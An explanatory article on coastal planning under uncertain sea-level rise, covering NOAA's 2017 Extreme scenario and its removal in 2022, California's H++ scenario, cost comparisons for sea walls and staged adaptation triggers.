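Bakker and colleagues designed these projections for people who want a robust plan, one that works tolerably well in many possible futures even if it is not the best in any of them. The table uses invented costs to show how a port could compare three walls this way. Each metre of wall costs 1 unit, and each metre of shortfall causes 20 units of flood damage, or 19 after subtracting the cost of the missing metre, so the ratio is the same 19 to 1. The third wall has wider foundations, which cost 0.2 units and let the port raise it later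 to 2.4 m for 1.5 units a metre.

| Wall | Cost if the sea rises 0.8 m | Cost if it rises 1.5 m | Cost if it rises 2.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.2 | 7.2 | 25.2 |
| 2.4 m | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 m, can be raised | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

Across the outcomes considered, the wall that can be raised costs at most 0.8 units more than the best choice, compared with 1.2 for the tall wall and 22.8 for the low wall. The port can make this comparison without deciding how likely each outcome is, but it still has to decide which outcomes to consider.

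Bakker and colleagues prefer a list of outcomes that is too wide over one that is too narrow, because at worst every option fails in an excessive case. In this example, if the port added a rise of 4.9 m to its list, all three walls would flood and their costs would differ by the same amounts as at 2.4 m, so the extra case would do harm only if the port built for it.

Another approach is to agree on a high but physically plausible figure. In *A High-End Estimate of Sea Level Rise for Practitioners* (2022), van de Wal and colleagues, a group of scientists and practitioners, estimated high-end contributions from each cause of sea-level rise. With about 2 °C of warming, their totals are up to 0.9 m by 2100 and 2.5 m by 2300. With about 5 °C, they are up to 1.6 m and 10.4 m. They particularly emphasize the timing of the break-up of Antarctica's ice shelves, which is very uncertain.

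A single figure is easier to use than three cases several metres apart. The 1.6 m figure also matches the upper end of the IPCC's low-confidence range for high emissions, although the two groups drew on much of the same research. But "high-end" has no fixed probability, so planners can't put the figure into the design formula, and those who need more protection than usual can't tell how much to add.

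### How an extreme scenario entered American guidance

American planners had to decide what to do with the cliff-collapse results almost as soon as they appeared. According to Kopp and colleagues, the 2016 paper created demand for projections before researchers could build a fast version of the model. Assessments for Boston and the State of California therefore inserted the Antarctic runs directly into an existing projection that year.

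The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that measures tides and sea level, led the federal response. Its 2017 report, *Global and Regional Sea Level Rise Scenarios for the United States*, gave six scenarios for global sea-level rise by 2100, from 0.3 m to a new "Extreme" case of 2.5 m. The highest scenario in the previous federal report was 2.0 m.

The extra half metre had support besides cliff collapse. The older 2.0 m limit came from a 2008 study that allowed 30 cm for thermal expansion, but a later study found that more than 50 cm was physically plausible. The 2008 study also allowed about 60 cm for Antarctica, which the 95th percentile of an expert survey suggested could be 30 cm too low. Groundwater pumping could add as much as 11 cm. Together these changes raise the limit to about 2.6 m, but only if every contribution is near its upper end. NOAA cited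 the cliff-collapse runs as further support.

The table shows the chance of exceeding the four higher scenarios under very high emissions. The probabilities come from the 2014 projection that Kopp and colleagues later revised, so they leave out the cliff-collapse runs.

| Scenario | Rise by 2100 | Chance of a higher rise |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 1.0 m | 17% |
| Intermediate-High | 1.5 m | 1.3% |
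| High | 2.0 m | 0.3% |
| Extreme | 2.5 m | 0.1% |

At these odds, the design formula would justify a wall for 2.5 m of sea-level rise only if a shortfall in height cost about a thousand times as much as an excess. With the cliff-collapse runs, a cost ratio of 19 to 1 justified a wall for 2.43 m. NOAA warned that the new Antarctic evidence, if it held up, might greatly increase the chances of the three highest scenarios.

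California's 2018 guidance included a similar scenario, called H++, with roughly 3 m of sea-level rise by 2100 and no assigned probability. Its figure was higher than the global one of 2.5 m partly because a shrinking Antarctic ice sheet exerts less gravitational pull on the ocean, so the sea rises more than average along distant American coasts.

### Why the extreme scenarios were dropped

Five years later, NOAA's *2022 Sea Level Rise Technical Report* dropped the Extreme scenario, whose probability the agency now considered "too low to merit inclusion". This left 2.0 m by 2100 as the highest federal scenario. The other five kept their 2100 values, but the higher ones now rise more slowly until about 2050 and faster towards the end of the century. NOAA attributes the change in timing to new observations, modelling and expert surveys, and to the more realistic treatment of ice sheets in the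 IPCC's 2021 report.

A low probability can't be the whole explanation, because NOAA included the Extreme scenario in 2017 even though its table gave that scenario at most a 0.1% chance. At the time, there was reason to think the true chance might be much higher. Revised estimates for 2100 from the cliff-collapse model were lower, which weakened that argument.

The evidence that sea level will rise more slowly over the next few decades is a weaker reason to drop the 2.5 m scenario, because Antarctica's losses by 2050 in the 2016 runs were a poor predictor of its losses by 2100. Also, the 95th percentile of the IPCC's low-confidence projections for high emissions is 2.3 m, slightly below that scenario. NOAA's decision to remove it was reasonable, but a rise of 2.5 m is still possible.

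Others think the scenarios are still too high. In *History of US sea level rise scenarios*, Weinkle argues that they have hardly changed since 2012, while the reasons given for them have. The 2.0 m scenario dates from 2008 and originally required ice loss to accelerate rapidly to extremely high limits. Weinkle is right about where the number came from, but newer evidence is also relevant, including the expert survey behind the IPCC's low-confidence range. NOAA says the possibility of rapid ice-sheet melt is a major reason its highest scenarios are so high.

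California followed in 2024. In the staff report on the new guidance, *Consideration of Adoption of the State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance*, Kimball (2024) explains that H++ is "higher than the best available science now supports". The state updated the evidence for H++ and used it in the Intermediate-High and High scenarios, which also brought California into line with the federal report.

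The new guidance still includes a wide range of high-end outcomes. According to Kimball, California's sea level will most likely rise by 0.8 feet (0.24 m) by 2050, and by 1.6 to 3.1 feet (0.5 to 0.9 m) by 2100. By 2150 the rise could be from 2.6 to 11.9 feet (0.8 to 3.6 m), and the state can't rule out more. For the most cautious approach, the guidance recommends testing plans against the Intermediate, Intermediate-High and High scenarios.

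### The cost of each mistake

Local governments had to work with H++, an extreme scenario, for about six years. The California State Association of Counties wrote in *Public Comment Period Open for Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) that it had caused "considerable challenges" for coastal planning. State law requires planners to use the best available science, and in practice they often turn to the state guidance for it. A 2023 law requires every coastal local government to prepare a sea-level plan by 2034, so an error in the guidance could affect plans along the whole coast.

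Some decisions based on a high scenario are hard to reverse. A county can't easily bring back a neighbourhood it has bought and demolished. It can lift a building ban when the science changes, but the owner may already have sold at a low price. Money spent on making a wall unnecessarily high is also unavailable for pumps, drains or defences elsewhere, though difficulty with planning doesn't prove that anyone has wasted money this way.

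Mathieu Morlighem, who led the simulations in which Thwaites Glacier's ice cliffs did not collapse, thinks the physics behind the IPCC's most extreme Antarctic projection is inaccurate. In Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely*, he says that "these projections are actually changing people's lives" and that planners frequently look at the high-end risk when they consider sea walls or moving people from low-lying land.

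Morlighem still considers high-end projections important for coastal planning, and he wants their physics to be right. His colleague Hélène Seroussi adds that the study does not challenge the IPCC's standard projections. Even without the disputed cliff rule, a high-end estimate would have to allow for ice retreating over a bed that deepens inland.

Building too low can cause much larger losses than building too high. NOAA argues that planners must account for "unlikely but possible" outcomes when they plan major infrastructure that will operate for a very long time or that a community can't do without. Surfrider, a group that campaigns to protect beaches, gives the example of California's two nuclear plants within a few hundred feet of the shore. It also wants communities to use the High scenario when they plan to preserve beaches. Caution doesn't always mean building more, because a high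 sea wall may protect the houses behind it while the beach in front disappears.

The lifetime of the asset therefore matters as much as the choice of scenario. A city budgeting for pumps and sandbags over the next decade can use a middle projection, because storms will vary far more than the projections do. Even the cliff-collapse runs changed the median for 2050 by only 2 cm. The disagreement about Antarctica matters mainly for structures that will still be standing late in the century, and most for those that nobody can raise or move.

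### Building in stages

In its guidance, California expects many projects to use "adaptation pathways", in which a community builds for a moderate rise and takes the next step when a measurement reaches an agreed trigger. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, adopted in 2012, does this for London. Its planners considered options from improving the Thames Barrier to building a new one, worked out how large a rise in extreme water levels each could handle, and tested them against an extreme case of 2.7 m. The agency monitors indicators including sea level and the condition of the defences, and can bring decisions forward if the water rises faster than expected.

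A trigger has to leave enough time to build. Suppose a port's wall can withstand 1.0 m of sea-level rise since 2000, and raising it takes 20 years. The table shows when work would have to start under NOAA's 2017 scenarios, ignoring local differences in sea level.

| Scenario | Sea level reaches 1.0 m | Work must start | Rise at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 2100 | 2080 | 0.71 m |
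| Intermediate-High | 2080 | 2060 | 0.60 m |
| High | 2070 | 2050 | 0.54 m |
| Extreme | about 2063 | about 2043 | about 0.48 m |

If the port starts work when the sea has risen 0.48 m, it will finish in time in all four scenarios. Under the Intermediate scenario, it will finish about 18 years early, which is a modest waste. If it waits until the sea has risen 0.71 m, it will finish about seven years late under the High scenario.

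Staging also makes the dispute over the Extreme scenario much less important. A port that builds once must choose between 2.0 and 2.5 m, but a port that builds in stages only has to choose between 0.54 and 0.48 m for its first stage. It can therefore include the extreme case at little cost, and it loses little if scientists later reject that case.

However, NOAA calculated these paths by assuming that ice loss speeds up steadily. It pointed out in 2017 that sea level could follow the Intermediate scenario early in the century and the High or Extreme one later. The 2022 revision worsens this problem because its higher scenarios start more slowly and then accelerate more. The slower start gives a port that begins now extra time to prepare, as NOAA says, but a port that waits for a trigger would have less time between the warning and the flood.

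A port can allow for this with a lower trigger, or by buying land, obtaining permits and designing the next stage in advance, so that the work itself takes less time. If raising the wall took 30 years instead of 20, the trigger that works in all four scenarios would fall from 0.48 to about 0.30 m, which the sea would reach in the mid-2040s even under the Intermediate scenario. The port could monitor the loss of ice shelves as well as sea level, since a glacier may speed up before the extra water is noticeable at the coast.

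Some structures, such as the foundations of a power station or the entrance to a road tunnel, can't be built in stages because they are hard to raise once in use. Their designers still have to choose between 2.0 and 2.5 m at the start, or find a site where the choice doesn't matter.
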